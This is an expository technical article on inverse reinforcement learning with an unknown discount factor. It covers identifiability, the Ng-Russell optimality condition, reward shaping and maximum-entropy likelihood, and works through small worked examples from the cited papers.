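# Inverse reinforcement learning when the discount factor is unknown

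## Rewards, discounting and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from a record of its choices. The agent can be a driver, a doctor or a foraging monkey. The unknown is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action according to how much the agent values it. Stuart Russell proposed the problem to machine-learning researchers in 1998. By then, economists had spent more than a decade on a closely related problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures and find that they arrived at similar mathematics from different starting points.

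An agent's behaviour depends on both its reward function and how much it values later rewards compared with earlier ones, which the usual models represent with a single number, the discount factor. Most methods assume that the observed agent's discount factor is known. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites seventeen works that follow this classic formulation. Nobody knows the discount factor of a real driver or monkey, and an analyst who wants to infer it must do so from the same record of choices used to infer the reward.

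### Markov decision processes

The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) for the next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s.

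The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with each reward shrunk by γ once for every step of delay:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]$$

The action value Q splits off the first step:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

The first term on the right is the immediate reward, and the second is the discounted value of the state the action leads to. Choices depend only on their sum. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe separating the two terms as the fundamental challenge of the inverse problem.

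In a description of an agent, the discount factor γ measures patience, or how far ahead the agent plans. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value with γ = 0.9, but only one ten-billionth with γ = 0.1. Zheng (2023) notes in *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often see γ as a mathematical convenience that keeps an infinite sum finite. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) gives a clinical example in which weaning a patient off treatment more aggressively implies a small discount factor, because it prioritizes immediate changes in the patient's condition.

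A hard-optimal agent always takes an action with the highest value, so V(s) = max_a Q(s,a). Rawat and Rust explain that for a given reward and a γ below 1, exactly one V satisfies this condition in every state. Unless actions tie, each state then has one best action and the policy is deterministic.

### A choice that turns on the discount factor

Zheng's thesis has a small example with four states. An agent at node 1 can step straight to an end node and collect 1. Alternatively it can pay 1 to move to node 2, and from there step to a different end node that pays 3. The direct step is worth 1 whatever the discount factor. The detour is worth

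$$Q(1,\text{detour})=-1+3\gamma$$

At γ = 0.9 the detour's value is 1.7, so a hard-optimal agent takes it. At γ = 0.1 its value is −0.7, so the agent takes the reward of 1 instead. (The thesis prints 0.1 rather than −0.7, apparently by mistake, but the choice is the same because 0.1 is also less than 1.) The choice switches at γ = 2/3. An observer who knew all the rewards and saw the agent take the detour could therefore conclude only that γ is at least 2/3.

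### Soft-optimal agents

Real agents sometimes act suboptimally. A hard-optimal model gives probability zero to any suboptimal action, so observing a single action rules out every reward function under which that action is suboptimal. Much of IRL instead assumes a soft-optimal agent, which maximises discounted reward plus an entropy bonus.

The entropy of a policy, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. It is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature λ (Zheng writes σ) is the weight on the entropy bonus, so the agent maximizes the expected sum of γᵗ(r + λH).

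In any one state, the agent then has to choose probabilities that maximise the average of Q plus λ times the entropy. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to one, makes each probability proportional to exp(Q/λ). Putting that back into the objective gives the soft Bellman equations:

$$V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

$$\pi(a|s)=\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda\big)$$

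Q is defined as before, but with this new V. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials smoothly approximates the maximum. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) shows that for λ = 1 it is at least the largest Q and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. For other temperatures, this upper limit on the gap scales with λ. As λ falls towards zero, the soft-optimal agent's behaviour approaches that of the hard-optimal agent, and as λ grows, its choices become closer to uniformly random.

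In the four-state example with λ = 1, the agent makes the detour 67% of the time at γ = 0.9 and about 15% of the time at γ = 0.1. (The slip in the thesis would matter here, because if the detour were worth 0.1, the agent would make it 29% of the time.) With γ held at 0.9, lowering the temperature to 0.1 makes the detour almost certain, while raising it to 10 reduces the detour's probability to 52%.

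In the economists' version, the agent picks the best option, but its payoffs include private shocks that the observer cannot see. Its choices therefore look random even if it doesn't value randomness for its own sake. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with matching scale and mean zero, the choice probabilities are exactly the ones above, so no record of states and actions can distinguish the two models.

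A soft-optimal agent takes every action with some positive probability, so an analyst can compare combinations of reward and discount factor by their likelihood, the probability that an agent with that combination would have made the recorded choices. Suppose the agent made the detour on seven trips out of ten. With the rewards known and λ = 1, that record is about 1,700 times as probable under γ = 0.9 as under γ = 0.1. This calculation uses the policy likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities of single actions. A different model, the trajectory likelihood, gives each whole path a probability proportional to the exponential of its discounted reward.

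### The inverse problem

The discussion so far has derived behaviour from a reward and a discount factor. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the usual inverse problem as finding the reward that best explains a set of trajectories, given an MDP with the reward missing. The trajectories record the states the agent visited and the actions it took, but not the rewards. To narrow the search, many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of a state or action. In Zheng's study of wild vervet monkeys, the features are the type of food and the distance to it, and the weights are unknown.

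In *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Giwa and Lee (2021) treat both the reward and the discount factor γ as unknown. They knew of no earlier attempt to estimate both within IRL. The analyst still knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, and looks for a reward and a γ that together account for the behaviour.

Part of the difficulty is limited data, which theorists set aside by asking what could be inferred if the agent's policy and the transition probabilities were known exactly. Cao and colleagues point out that the observed frequencies converge on both if the record is long enough and the agent keeps returning to every state. A quantity is identified if exact knowledge of the policy and transition probabilities would determine it. More data of the same kind will not help recover a quantity that is not identified.

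In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard defined a well-posed problem as one whose solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the data. Giwa and Lee observe that IRL does not meet these conditions. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal under any discount factor, so a solution exists but is not unique. Continuity is also doubtful. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that none of the three standard models of behaviour, which include hard-optimal and soft-optimal agents, can guarantee that a small change in the observed policy produces only a small error in the inferred reward.

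Uniqueness also fails for rewards that look sensible. Suppose the observer of the four-state agent does not know the payoff at the end of the detour. A patient agent with γ = 0.9 and a payoff of 3 values the detour at 1.7, as does an impatient agent with γ = 0.1 and a payoff of 27. Node 2 offers only one way forward, so the two agents behave identically everywhere, at any temperature. Seeing the agent take the detour seven times in ten seemed to be strong evidence of patience, but it does not help the observer tell these two agents apart.

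### Imitation and prediction

How much this matters depends on what the analyst wants the reward for. The analyst may want to build a machine that imitates the agent in the same environment. Skalse and Abate remark that the inferred preferences then need not be the agent's real ones, as long as they help the machine imitate it. Either account of the four-state agent would be adequate for this purpose.

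The other aim is to recover the actual reward so as to predict what the agent will do when something changes. Cao and colleagues tie this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which holds that people's decision rules shift when government policy shifts, so patterns fitted under the old policy mislead under the new one. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and varied the tax little, leaving almost no history from which to extrapolate the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences, then computed how they would behave under taxes that Denmark had never tried. In machine learning, Arora and Doshi repeat Russell's argument that a reward transfers better than a policy, because even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while leaving the agent's goals as they were.

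A wrong discount factor is much more dangerous for that second aim. If we add one extra stop, with no reward, between node 2 and the payoff, the patient agent values the detour at −1 + 0.81 × 3 = 1.43 and, if hard-optimal, still takes it. The impatient agent values it at −1 + 0.01 × 27 = −0.73 and goes straight to the end. Two explanations that no observation could separate in the old environment therefore give opposite predictions in the new one. An error in the reward can cancel an error in γ only while delays stay fixed.

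Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, under each of the standard models and in all but trivial environments, an analyst who assumes the wrong γ has no guarantee that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. Assuming the wrong temperature λ matters far less, since for a soft-optimal agent it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant. They also show that even with the correct γ, no method based on these models can guarantee a reward that carries over to every other environment.

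Assuming the wrong discount factor can also make imitation fail. Giwa and Lee generate behaviour from an agent with γ = 0.35 that prefers a nearby reward of 1 to a distant reward of 10, then fit a reward to that behaviour assuming γ = 0.9. An agent optimising the fitted reward heads for the distant state instead. This is a single five-state example with one fitting method, and the failure could be due to the wrong γ, a poor fit, or both.

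*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the impossibility results require exactly the same optimal policies, and that a nearly correct γ will presumably yield similar ones. The second point is a reasonable conjecture, but it is weakest near a switching point, where a small change in γ changes the optimal policy. With the original payoffs, a hard-optimal agent in the four-state example takes the direct step at γ = 0.66 and the detour at γ = 0.67.

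## Why a zero reward fits any behaviour under any discount factor

When a hard-optimal agent takes the detour in the four-state example, the observer learns one inequality, that the detour is worth at least as much as the direct step. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derives the corresponding inequalities for any MDP with finitely many states and actions. The observed policy is optimal under a reward exactly when that reward satisfies all of these inequalities, and a reward of zero always does.

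### The Ng and Russell condition

Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, so that it is a list R of n numbers, one per state. Suppose also that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in states it rarely visits. Let P_a* be the n × n matrix of transition probabilities under that policy, where row s holds the probabilities of each next state after the agent's chosen action in s. The value of the policy is the current reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, V = R + γP_a*V. Solving for V gives

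$$V=(I-\gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}R$$

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists for any γ below 1 and equals the sum I + γP_a* + γ²P_a*² + ….

Now let the agent deviate once, taking some other action a in state s and then going back to its policy. It collects R(s) either way, so the deviation only changes where it goes next. The deviation doesn't pay if the average of V over the next states is at least as high after the observed action as after a. By a standard result in dynamic programming, if no single deviation pays in any state, no longer series of deviations pays either. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when

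$$(P_{a^*}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action }a$$

Here P_a is the transition matrix of an agent that takes action a everywhere, and the inequality must hold in every row. (The derivation divides both sides by γ, so it needs γ above 0. An agent with γ = 0 and a state-only reward is indifferent between all its actions.)

The factors are easiest to read from right to left. R gives the reward in each state. The middle factor converts these rewards into long-run values. Its entry in row i and column j is the expected number of visits to state j by an agent starting from i, where a visit after t steps counts as γ^t. The first factor compares where the observed action leads with where the alternative leads. The discount factor γ appears only in the middle term, which is multiplied by the unknown R, and the observer learns only the sign of the product.

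In the four-state example, the agent has a choice only at node 1. Let the rewards be R₂ at node 2, R_E at the end of the detour and R_D at the end of the direct step, with no reward afterwards. The detour is then optimal exactly when R₂ + γR_E ≥ R_D. With the original rewards of −1, 3 and 1, this gives γ ≥ 2/3, as before.

### Zero and constant rewards

If R = 0, the left-hand side is zero for any transition probabilities and any γ, so the condition holds as 0 ≥ 0. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) points out that this happens in every IRL problem. Assuming a linear reward doesn't rule this out, because setting all the weights to zero gives R = 0. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) lists this as the trivial solution of the linear problem.

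A constant reward also fits any behaviour under any discount factor, provided the process never ends. If every state gives reward c, every state has value c/(1 − γ), so it makes no difference where an action leads. If the process can end, a positive constant reward favours whatever lasts longest. With a reward of 1 per step in the four-state example, the detour is worth 1 + γ and the direct step only 1.

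Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the condition geometrically. They treat each row of the matrix product as a point in n-dimensional space. A non-zero reward fits if all the points lie on one side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to the reward vector, or on the plane itself. They sort problems into those where some reward makes the policy strictly optimal, those where non-zero rewards can only produce ties, and those where no non-zero reward fits. In defining the last category, they overlook constant rewards, which always fit in their setting.

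For some policies, however, the only state-only rewards that fit are constant. One example is an agent that can move between two rooms but always stays where it is. Staying is optimal in the first room only if R₁ ≥ R₂, and in the second only if R₂ ≥ R₁, so the two rewards must be equal. The agent is then indifferent between staying and moving, and the reward doesn't explain why it stays.

### Why banning zero is not enough

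Rewards that depend on the action can easily explain the agent in the two rooms, since staying put might itself be rewarded. Such a reward explains the agent's behaviour if no action has a positive advantage. The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), the gain from taking it once instead of following the policy. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines the feasible set of rewards by this condition.

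An analyst who forbids zero and constant rewards will still find something in that set for every deterministic policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a reward of 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for every other action. They use it with a "greedy" agent that looks no further than the immediate reward, but it works just as well for a patient one. Following the policy earns 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ). Deviating once earns 0 now and 1 at every later step, so the cost of the deviation is

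$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}=1$$

The cost is exactly 1 in every state, for every γ below 1, wherever the actions lead. The policy is strictly optimal, with no ties, and the size of the gap gives no reason to prefer one discount factor to another. (If the process can end, a reward of 0 for the observed action and −1 for the others does the same job.)

This observed-action reward only restates the policy. It is a terrible account of what the agent wants, because it implies that a driver who turns left at a junction would keep turning left after the road had been rerouted. But it fits the data perfectly, and so do nearby rewards. The policy stays strictly optimal if every entry changes by less than (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 at γ = 0.9. Any ban on such rewards would therefore have to cover a whole region.

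### The set of all solutions

For a fixed γ, the inequalities are linear in the reward, so adding two solutions or multiplying one by a positive number gives another solution. The solutions therefore form a cone with its tip at zero. Each γ has its own cone. When rewards can depend on actions, the observed-action reward lies strictly inside every cone, so a deterministic policy cannot by itself rule out any discount factor below 1.

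Rewards that fit the behaviour under different discount factors may add up to one that doesn't fit it. Suppose again that the agent takes the detour, and let the direct step have zero reward. A reward of −1 at node 2 and 2 at the end of the detour fits if γ is at least 1/2. A reward of 1 at node 2 and −3 at the end fits if γ is at most 1/3. Their sum is 0 at node 2 and −1 at the end, which makes the detour a mistake at every positive γ. An analyst who averages rewards that fit under different discount factors can therefore end up with one that doesn't explain the behaviour.

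So a solution always exists, but neither the reward nor γ is unique. Hadamard's remaining condition, continuity, has a clear meaning only once some rule selects one solution for each set of data, and that solution may then jump when the data barely change. Komanduru and Honorio describe a case of this kind, in which non-zero rewards can only produce ties. A tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities then gives the problem either strict solutions or none, and they conclude that no finite sample would be enough to solve it.

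One way to restore uniqueness is to ask for the whole feasible set instead of a single reward. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* credits several recent works with this move and calls the resulting problem well-posed. Continuity then depends on how one measures the distance between two sets, and *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* found no commonly agreed measure. If γ is unknown, the full set of solutions also contains every γ, so the answer is unique but uninformative about the agent's patience. (For soft-optimal agents, whose choice frequencies reveal how much worse the other actions are, equations replace the inequalities and the set is smaller.)

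### Potential-based shaping

The observed-action reward looks contrived, but a result from a different problem makes it hard to exclude by insisting on sensible rewards. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which changes to a reward leave the optimal policies unchanged. They were interested in shaping, which means adding extra rewards during training to guide a learning agent. Careless additions can backfire, as in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm quoted in slides from a University of Toronto course. They rewarded an agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and the agent drove in circles around its starting point.

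The safe additions come from a potential Φ, which assigns an arbitrary number to each state. To the reward for moving from s to s′, the designer adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Along any path, the discounted additions cancel in pairs. The step into a state adds its potential and the step out subtracts it, with the same discount on both, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. If the process can end, Φ must be zero at the end states. Every action value in a state s falls by the same amount Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from positive rescaling, any other change to the reward may change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the MDP. In IRL the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the policy, so the cone of solutions also contains rewards that differ from the true one by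 more than rescaling and shaping.

The γ in this formula is the agent's own discount factor, so which additions are harmless depends on the agent. Take the patient agent with γ = 0.9, which gets a reward of −1 for reaching node 2 and a reward of 3 at the end. Let Φ be 3 at node 2 and 0 elsewhere. Shaping adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the first reward, making it 1.7, and subtracts 3 from the second, making it 0. The detour is still worth 1.7 to the patient agent, but all of its reward now comes on the first step, so it is worth 1.7 to an agent with any discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.1 refuses the detour under the original rewards and takes it under the shaped ones.

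The same trick works in every MDP. Choose the potential of each state to be its value, Φ(s) = V(s). On average over the next states, the shaped reward for an action is then

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s')-V(s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

which is the advantage. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for all the others, so an agent with this reward never needs to look ahead, and the policy is optimal at every γ. Any explanation of a policy, however sensible its reward and whatever its discount factor, can be turned in this way into an explanation that fits under all discount factors. An analyst who wants to exclude such rewards needs grounds for doing so from outside the behaviour, for instance knowledge that only the destinations matter to the agent.

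### Choosing a reward by its margin

Ng and Russell's own remedy was to keep the condition and add a rule for choosing among the rewards that satisfy it. Their rule prefers rewards under which the observed action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, and it penalises large rewards. As Komanduru and Honorio state it, the analyst solves

$$\max_R\;\sum_s \min_{a\neq a^*}\big[(P_{a^*}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}R\big](s)\;-\;\kappa\sum_s|R(s)|$$

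subject to the original condition and to a limit R_max on the size of each entry. The minimum picks out the closest competitor in each state, and κ sets the strength of the penalty (many papers write it λ). Because it charges for absolute size, the penalty tends to produce sparse rewards, with many entries at exactly zero. The limit is necessary because doubling a reward doubles both its margin and its penalty. If any reward has a positive score, doubling it improves the score without end. If none does, the best choice is zero again, which is what happens when κ is too large.

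The behaviour affects this programme only by determining which actions count as observed. Every reward that meets the condition explains those actions equally well. The score then ranks these rewards by margin and size, but the agent's choices provide no evidence about either. Ng and Russell describe the criteria as "natural heuristics" in the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and Komanduru and Honorio likewise call them choices made to obtain a unique solution.

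The four-state example shows how much the inferred reward depends on the convention. Suppose the limit is 1, κ = 0.5, and the agent takes the detour. The margin is R₂ + γR_E − R_D. Raising R₂ or lowering R_D by one unit adds 1 to the margin and 0.5 to the penalty, so the programme sets R₂ = 1 and R_D = −1. The true payoffs have the opposite signs. Raising R_E by one unit adds only γ to the margin for the same penalty, so the programme sets R_E to 1 if γ is above 0.5 and to 0 if it is below. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.51 therefore concludes that the agent values the end of the detour as highly as the limit allows, while one who assumes γ = 0.49 concludes that the agent doesn't value it.

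Giwa and Lee report the same kind of instability. When they varied γ but kept the demonstrations and the penalty fixed, the reward from Ng and Russell's programme changed significantly. They attribute this to the preference for sparse rewards.

Letting the programme choose γ as well would not help. In the example, its estimate of the agent's patience would not depend on what the agent did. The best achievable score is 1 for γ up to 0.5 and 0.5 + γ above that, so the programme would pick the largest γ allowed. If the agent had taken the direct step instead, the optimal rewards would change sign but the scores would be the same, so the programme would again pick the largest γ.

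Other conventions exclude the zero reward more directly. Komanduru and Honorio require every margin to be at least 1 and choose the smallest reward that meets this requirement. They prove that, with enough data, this reward makes the observed policy optimal under the true transition probabilities. The proof guarantees that the reward fits the behaviour for the γ the analyst supplied, but many wrong rewards would fit too. *Online inverse reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems* (2018) assumes that one of the reward weights is already known, which excludes the zero reward and fixes the scale. In the four-state example, fixing the direct payoff at 1 leaves the condition R₂ + γR_E ≥ 1, which some rewards satisfy for every γ.

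### Giwa and Lee's five-state example

Armstrong and Mindermann report that maximum-entropy methods have mostly replaced margin methods. Giwa and Lee used one, an algorithm by Ziebart and colleagues, in their five-state example, where the reward fitted at the wrong discount factor led to the distant payoff instead of the near one. If the action they label a4 is a move to S4, and so on, as the numbering suggests, the full results are:

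| State | True reward | Agent's move (γ = 0.35) | Fitted reward | Best move under fitted reward (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | to S4 | 0.1 | to S2 |
| S2 | −8 | to S3 | 0.5 | to S3 |
| S3 | 0 | to S5 | 5.0 | to S5 |
| S4 | 1 | end | −0.1 | end |
| S5 | 10 | end | 9.9 | end |

Giwa and Lee present this as evidence of how critical the discount factor is, but the Ng and Russell condition suggests a different diagnosis. For the agent in S1 to prefer S4 to the long route through S2 and S3 to S5, the rewards must satisfy

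$$R_4\;\ge\;R_2+\gamma R_3+\gamma^2R_5$$

With the true rewards, the right-hand side is about −6.8 at γ = 0.35 and 0.1 at γ = 0.9, both below 1. A hard-optimal agent with these rewards would go to S4 at either discount factor and would switch only above about γ = 0.95, so assuming γ = 0.9 did not force the analyst into a wrong prediction.

The error is in the fitted reward. At γ = 0.9, the left side of the condition is −0.1 and the right side is about 13. The condition fails at every other γ too, because R₂ alone is larger than R₄. The algorithm therefore returned a reward that contradicts the demonstrated choice in S1. Giwa and Lee show no fit at γ = 0.35, so it is unclear whether using the correct discount factor would have prevented this. Checking the condition would have exposed the bad fit, but it could not have recovered the agent's γ of 0.35, since the true reward satisfies the condition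 at every γ up to about 0.95 and other rewards satisfy it above that.

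## How the maximum-entropy likelihood rejects the zero reward

The Ng and Russell condition only tests whether the observed behaviour is optimal under a reward, and every behaviour is optimal under a zero reward. The maximum-entropy likelihood is a stricter test because the probabilities of all possible paths must add up to one. A zero reward makes every path equally attractive, so it can't make any one of them very probable.

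The four-state example has two paths, the detour and the direct step. An agent with zero reward has no reason to prefer either, so suppose it takes each half the time. Any particular record of ten trips then has probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. A reward that makes the detour 70% likely gives a particular record with seven detours a probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022, which is 2.3 times as high. With seventy detours in a hundred trips, the ratio would be about 3,700. The zero reward therefore explains the behaviour poorly, even though the behaviour is still optimal under it.

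In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues turned this idea into a general method to model taxi drivers' routes.

### Deriving the trajectory likelihood

Suppose that every trip starts in the same state and lasts a fixed number of steps. Suppose also that transitions are deterministic, so that each action leads to one known next state. The agent's choices then fully determine its path τ, and the number of feasible paths is finite. Each path has a discounted feature total

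$$f_\gamma(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t\,\phi(s_t)$$

where φ(s_t) is the list of features at step t (which may also depend on the action). If the reward is linear with weights w, the path's discounted reward is U(τ) = w·f_γ(τ). Let f̂_γ be the average of the feature totals over the recorded paths.

The analyst looks for a probability distribution P over all feasible paths under which the average feature totals equal the observed ones. A linear reward depends on a path only through its feature totals. As Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an imitator that matches these totals on average therefore earns the same average reward as the agent, whatever the agent's true weights are. This guarantee holds only for the γ used to compute the totals.

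Many distributions usually meet the requirement. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. Entropy here measures how evenly P spreads over whole paths, not over the actions in one state. Arora and Doshi describe this choice as requiring the fewest assumptions beyond the requirement itself. Gleave and Toyer mention a more formal justification. If an adversary picks the true distribution from those that meet the requirement, the maximum-entropy distribution gives the best guarantee on the log loss, the average of −log P over the paths that actually occur.

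The problem is therefore

$$\max_P\;-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau)f_\gamma(\tau)=\hat f_\gamma,\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau)=1$$

To solve it, attach a multiplier to each constraint. Call the multipliers for the features w and the one for the total probability μ. The Lagrangian is

$$L=-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)+w\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau)f_\gamma(\tau)-\hat f_\gamma\Big)-\mu\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau)-1\Big)$$

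The probability of each path is a separate variable. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

$$-\log P(\tau)-1+w\cdot f_\gamma(\tau)-\mu=0$$

so P(τ) equals exp(w·f_γ(τ)) divided by exp(1 + μ). That divisor is the same for all paths, and since the probabilities add up to one, it must equal the sum of the numerators. The result is the trajectory likelihood:

$$P(\tau)=\frac{\exp(U(\tau))}{Z},\qquad U(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t\,w\cdot\phi(s_t),\qquad Z=\sum_{\tau'}\exp(U(\tau'))$$

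Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so this distribution is the unique maximizer. Zheng gives the same derivation but at one step writes exp(μ + 1) as the inverse of the sum, though the final formula is correct. The multipliers that enforce the constraints are the reward weights. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that the reward is linear in the features because the constraints are about features.

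Ziebart and colleagues summed the features without discounting. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses discounted sums but takes γ as given. Giwa and Lee treated γ as a second unknown and looked for the w and γ that together maximise the likelihood.

Giwa and Lee write their sums over the set of demonstrations, but they must mean the set of all feasible paths. If P covered only the recorded paths, giving each of them equal probability would match the observed totals. The maximum-entropy solution would then have w = 0, which is the zero reward. The evidence against the zero reward comes from the paths that the agent could have taken but didn't.

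### Entropy and likelihood

The average log-likelihood of the recorded paths is

$$\ell(w,\gamma)=w\cdot\hat f_\gamma-\log Z(w,\gamma)$$

The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to w is the observed feature total minus the total expected under P. Setting it to zero gives the feature-matching constraint, so for a given γ, maximising the likelihood and maximising the entropy produce the same weights.

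Maximizing likelihood and maximizing entropy lead to different choices of γ. At the best weights for a given γ, the entropy of the fitted distribution is exactly −ℓ, so the γ with the highest likelihood is the one whose maximum-entropy distribution has the lowest entropy. The maximum-entropy principle can justify the exponential form at each γ, but choosing between values of γ needs a separate argument, which here is ordinary maximum likelihood.

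### Why transitions have to be deterministic

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that the simple exponential form holds only in deterministic environments, because random transitions make a path depend partly on luck. Ziebart and colleagues handle this by multiplying exp(U(τ)) by the probabilities of the transitions along the path. They present this as an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

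Gleave and Toyer show that the approximation can make the modelled agent seek risk, because a large enough reward outweighs its low probability. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 for certain, while another earns 5 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, for an average of −0.4. A soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 takes the gamble about 20% of the time, but the approximate formula predicts 85%. The formula also predicts that the agent receives the 5 in 83% of all trials, although only one gamble in ten yields it.

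Giwa and Lee's derivation doesn't strictly apply to their own experiments, because moves in their grid world succeed with probability 0.7.

### When zero is still the best fit

With w = 0, every path has a discounted reward of zero, whatever the discount factor γ. If there are N feasible paths, each has probability 1/N, and the average log-likelihood is −log N. If the agent chooses uniformly among its paths, the zero reward is the best explanation and the record contains no information about γ.

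For any other behaviour, the slope of the log-likelihood at w = 0 shows whether some other reward fits better. The slope is the observed feature total minus the average total over all feasible paths. If it is not zero, a small change in w in its direction improves the fit. So the zero reward can be the best fit only if the agent's feature totals equal the average for uniformly random paths.

The converse holds too, because for a fixed γ the log-likelihood is concave in w. (Ziebart and colleagues call it convex, but they are maximising it and must mean concave.) With a single weight, the second derivative is minus the variance of the feature total, which is a sum over pairs of paths:

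$$\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial w^2}=-\sum_{i<j}P(\tau_i)\,P(\tau_j)\,\big(f_\gamma(\tau_i)-f_\gamma(\tau_j)\big)^2$$

Zheng proves concavity by pairing up the terms in this way. Each squared difference is at least zero, so the expression can't be positive. With several weights, the same argument works along any straight line through weight space. Any point where the slope is zero is therefore a global maximum, and an uphill search can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. The argument doesn't extend to γ, because U is linear in w but not in γ.

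If γ is unknown, the zero reward remains the best fit overall only if the feature totals match for every γ. This is a demanding condition, because it requires the agent's average features at each step to equal those of random paths. An agent that strongly prefers some paths to others could meet it only if its preferences concern something the features leave out.

When all paths have the same length, a constant reward adds the same amount to every U(τ), and this amount cancels against Z. A constant reward alone therefore predicts uniform behaviour and fits the data as poorly as the zero reward does. Adding a constant to a reward that does fit leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the constant is harmless and undetectable.

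### Three paths and one weight

Zheng's thesis has a three-node example that is small enough to solve by hand. Moving into node 3 from either of the other nodes earns w, and moving between nodes 1 and 2 earns nothing. Once in node 3, the agent stays there with no further reward. An agent that starts at node 1 and makes two moves has three possible paths. Zheng computes their probabilities for w = 1 and γ = 0.1:

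| Path | Discounted reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3, then stay | w | 0.564 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | γw | 0.229 |
| 1 → 2 → 1 | 0 | 0.207 |

The numerators are e¹, e^0.1 and 1, and Z is their sum, 4.823. Call the three probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Dividing one by another removes Z, so an observer who knows them exactly can work backwards:

$$w=\log\frac{p_1}{p_3},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\log(p_2/p_3)}{\log(p_1/p_3)}$$

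This returns w = 1 and γ = 0.1. If all three probabilities are equal, w = 0 and the formula for γ becomes 0/0, which is the flat case again. The formula gives a γ between 0 and 1 only if p₂ lies between p₁ and p₃.

A finite record gives only estimates of these probabilities, so we need to know how sharply the likelihood distinguishes the true parameters from the alternatives. The next table gives the mean log-likelihood per path at several fixed values of γ, with the best weight for each, when the paths occur in the true proportions. The last column shows how many times more probable a record of 100 such paths is under the true parameters than under that row's parameters.

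| γ | Best w | Mean log-likelihood | Advantage of the truth over 100 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (true) | 1.00 | −0.987 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.95 | −0.988 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | −1.001 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | −1.048 | about 450 |
| any | 0 (imposed) | −1.099 | about 70,000 |

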